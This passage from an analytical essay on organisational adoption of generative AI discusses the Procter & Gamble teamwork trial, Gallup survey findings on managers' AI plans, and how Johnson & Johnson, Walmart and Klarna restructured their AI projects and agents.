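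The problem is probably not unique to AI. *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification*, an earlier study by Kellogg, followed a medical centre's introduction of digital technology for a year and a half. Kellogg found that problems with participation and free riding could leave less powerful staff with more work and less autonomy. AI may make such problems worse if its tools need more frequent revision, but neither study measured whether it does.

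### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The journal version of their paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, covers 791 employees, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. This design can separate the effect of AI from the effect of working with a colleague. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as is usual in the company's early product work.

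Participants spent a day online developing an idea for a real problem in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. Those with AI had an hour's training and then used a tool based on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how.

The table shows average quality, measured in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI, and the share of proposals that ranked in the top tenth. Asterisks mark differences from that group that are significant at the 5% level.

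| | Average quality | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 0.25* | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37* | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39* | 15.0%* |

AI raised average quality by 0.37 for people working alone and by about 0.15 for pairs. The interaction between AI and pairing is therefore about −0.23, which would make them substitutes, whereas Bresnahan and colleagues found that computers and teamwork were complements in the 1990s. However, the reported figures put the interaction only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so AI may have helped pairs as much as individuals. The comparison with the 1990s is also limited because a pair that meets for one day is very different from a team that manages its own production.

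For the best proposals, the interaction has the opposite sign. AI and pairing together raised the share in the top tenth by 3.6 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. This estimate is even less precise because few proposals reached the top tenth, about 19 from the 126 pairs with AI and 9 from the 154 people working alone without it.

A pair also uses twice as many people. If two employees work separately with AI, each has a 7.7% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or 14.8%, almost the same as the 15.0% for a pair with AI. The company would still have to recognise the better proposal, and AI did not seem to help with that. Each participant or pair first produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared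 with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random pick.

### Technical and commercial ideas

AI also made the proposals of researchers and commercial staff more alike. When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose ideas about the market. With AI, both groups proposed a similar mix. Experts rated technical and commercial proposals similarly, so the change did not lower quality.

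Pairing a researcher with a commercial employee did not reliably produce a balanced proposal. Without AI, the pairs' proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, which the study's researchers think reflects whichever partner had more influence. With AI, more proposals fell in between. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the solutions from pairs without AI as more balanced. That may be true of their average, but proposals clustered at both ends can have a balanced average even if few of them are balanced.

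A company could use this result to change when departments meet. A researcher might draft a product idea with AI, including its price and likely customers, and bring in a commercial colleague only when there is a draft to criticise. Other firms seem to want this. *Humans in the Loop* (MIT Industrial Performance Center, 2026), based on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, identifies three common uses of generative AI, one of which is to combine what several experts might say so that one person can take on a project.

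Employees who rarely develop products also gained substantially from AI. Those who worked alone with it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than similar employees without it. Pairing such employees with a colleague raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, although that estimate is very imprecise.

But the experiment ended with proposals, so it did not cover the repeated changes that a product needs before launch, or whether managers stay committed to a plan. A commercial manager who helped to write a plan may be more likely to defend its budget six months later than one who received it finished. Most of the partners hardly knew each other, so the experiment also provides little evidence about established teams.

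The day may give too cheerful a picture of working with AI. Participants who used AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than those who did not. At LegalCo, over a much longer period, people lost interest as the checking and revising grew. In an interview with Laura Counts, Xingqi Maggie Ye describes an eight-month study of a technology company where staff had broad access to generative AI, but the tools did not free up their time.

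The experiment also did not vary who had authority. Procter & Gamble set the problems, reminded everyone of its standard framework for solving them and promised to show the best proposals to the heads of its business units. Individuals gained from AI inside a large company with well-defined routines, but they did not decide which products the company would make. Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's researchers, argues in One Useful Thing's *Making AI Work* that individual gains from AI do not automatically become gains for the organisation, which also has to change how it works.

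### Managers who explain what AI is for

Managers can influence whether staff experiment. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026), who works at Gallup, used the company's surveys of more than 30,000 American workers. The share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 9.7% in 2023 to 27.4% in early 2026. Most of the growth since mid-2025 has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones. By late 2025, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with just over 20% of employees who didn't manage anyone.

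The survey asked workers whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. Those who said yes were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after Makridis controlled for their characteristics and their views of the workplace. The difference is very large, but some of it probably arises because people who use AI every day are more likely to have read their company's plan for it.

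Two workers at the same firm may also answer differently. Graduates and full-time staff reported a clear plan more often than others, and Makridis acknowledges that the answers partly reflect how much each person hears. Workers who had recently received meaningful feedback were also more likely to report one, even when he controlled for trust in leaders and other workplace conditions. He suggests that employees infer their organisation's strategy from how managers talk to them rather than from formal announcements.

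Makridis also tested whether a clear plan changes how AI use relates to people's experience of work. Without a plan, frequent users were about as engaged in their jobs as people who seldom or never used AI. With a plan, they were about 0.20 standard deviations more engaged. Most of this apparent complementarity between AI and clear management reflected lasting differences between workers, such as ambition or optimism. When he compared each worker only with the same worker at other times, the estimated interaction between AI use and having a plan fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

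The results for burnout are less consistent. Frequent users without a plan reported burnout 0.12 standard deviations higher than people who seldom or never used AI, and a plan offset about two-thirds of the difference. This offset almost disappeared when the same workers were compared over time. Among people who changed employers, however, frequent use without a plan was associated with burnout 0.27 standard deviations higher, and a plan offset nearly all of the increase. A new job changes much besides the AI plan, and Makridis does not claim to have identified causes.

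Trust in leaders seems to affect how people use AI as well as how often. Frequent users who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains, and used AI more for learning and generating ideas than for automating routine work. This fits the theory that people experiment more when an early mistake will not damage their careers. But workers estimated these gains themselves, and people who like their employer may also be more positive about its technology.

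These results complement Bick and colleagues' finding that encouragement from employers predicts AI use. Neither covers older software, so neither can show that AI needs clear guidance more than older software does.

### Many trials, fewer projects

Central support may also include stopping projects. Johnson & Johnson spent about a year trying generative AI across its business. *AI Insights from Big Pharma* reports that a central board oversaw as many as 900 experiments, and that 10% to 15% of the uses produced about 80% of the value. The company then chose a short list of projects and moved responsibility for them to particular departments.

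By those figures, the average project in the successful group was worth roughly 23 to 36 times as much as the average project outside it. A difference that large makes it sensible to stop most projects, but it does not show that managers at headquarters could have picked the successful ones at the start. If they could not, the company needed to run many cheap trials before making a short list.

Johnson & Johnson kept some decisions central, restricting which projects could continue, while giving departments more responsibility for the ones it kept. Its chief information officer, Jim Swanson, told the investor Asheem Chandna in *Gen AI Present and Future* that the company had councils for AI and data, and a group that reviewed nearly 900 uses for ethical, regulatory and compliance risks. Anyone who wanted to use generative AI tools had to take a course, and 47,000 employees had taken it.

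By the summer of 2025, Walmart had dozens of AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks such as pricing goods or arranging time off. Its technology chief, Suresh Kumar, said in Tech Brew's *Can Walmart’s ‘super agents’ come to the rescue?* (2025) that having a separate agent for every use quickly overwhelms people. Walmart therefore grouped them under four "super agents", one each for shoppers, store staff, developers, and suppliers and advertisers. Each super agent passes requests to the right smaller agent.

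With Walmart's shared system, an employee who wants a day off no longer has to know which AI agent handles the request. Teams can still experiment locally by building and sharing small "nano agents", which Customer Experience Dive reports can take as little as a week. The system may even encourage these experiments, because a team's new agent can reach other staff more easily.

Both companies are describing their own success, and neither account compares the new arrangement with the old one. *Managing AI* (Huber, 2024) offers some broader evidence that firms need different structures at different stages. In its case studies, organisations moved back and forth between central and local control as they introduced AI. In a separate statistical analysis, the structures associated with starting to use AI differed from those associated with using it widely or deeply. Structures within departments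 mattered most for deep use. This could explain why Johnson & Johnson handed its selected projects to departments, and it suggests that a single choice between central and local control is too simple.

### Agents and management layers

Agents may increase the need for shared rules, because they can act on a firm's systems as well as give advice. In TechRadar's *How to solve agent sprawl*, an opinion article from August 2026, Derek Thompson warns that departments are installing agents without coordination, on different models and under different rules. Suppose a sales agent offers a customer a discount and a finance agent cancels it because the invoice looks wrong. Each department may be happy with its own agent even though the firm has annoyed the customer. Thompson gives no data on how common such problems are. A firm could improve coordination through common standards without moving every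 decision to headquarters.

Klarna, a payments company, eliminated 700 customer service jobs and replaced them with AI agents. It later hired some people back, according to IESE Insight, which suggests that its executives had expected too much of the agents. But the company did not necessarily lose money overall, since it may have needed far fewer than 700 people to handle the cases that the agents could not.

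Those jobs were in customer service, not management. Executives' statements that AI allows them to remove a layer of management are likewise evidence of what they intend. To learn whether a firm gained from removing the layer, a researcher would have to compare its later performance with that of similar firms that adopted the same AI and kept their managers. Lower costs in the first year would not be enough evidence, because any firm that dismisses managers saves their salaries immediately.

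Removing managers could also reduce the support that experimentation seems to need. If a manager's team grows from six people to twelve, the manager has half as much time for each person. Staff may then get less feedback and less help deciding which uses of AI are safe to try. A firm could replace some of that help with technical experts and shared forums, as NE Health did, but it would have to pay for them out of what it saved on managers.
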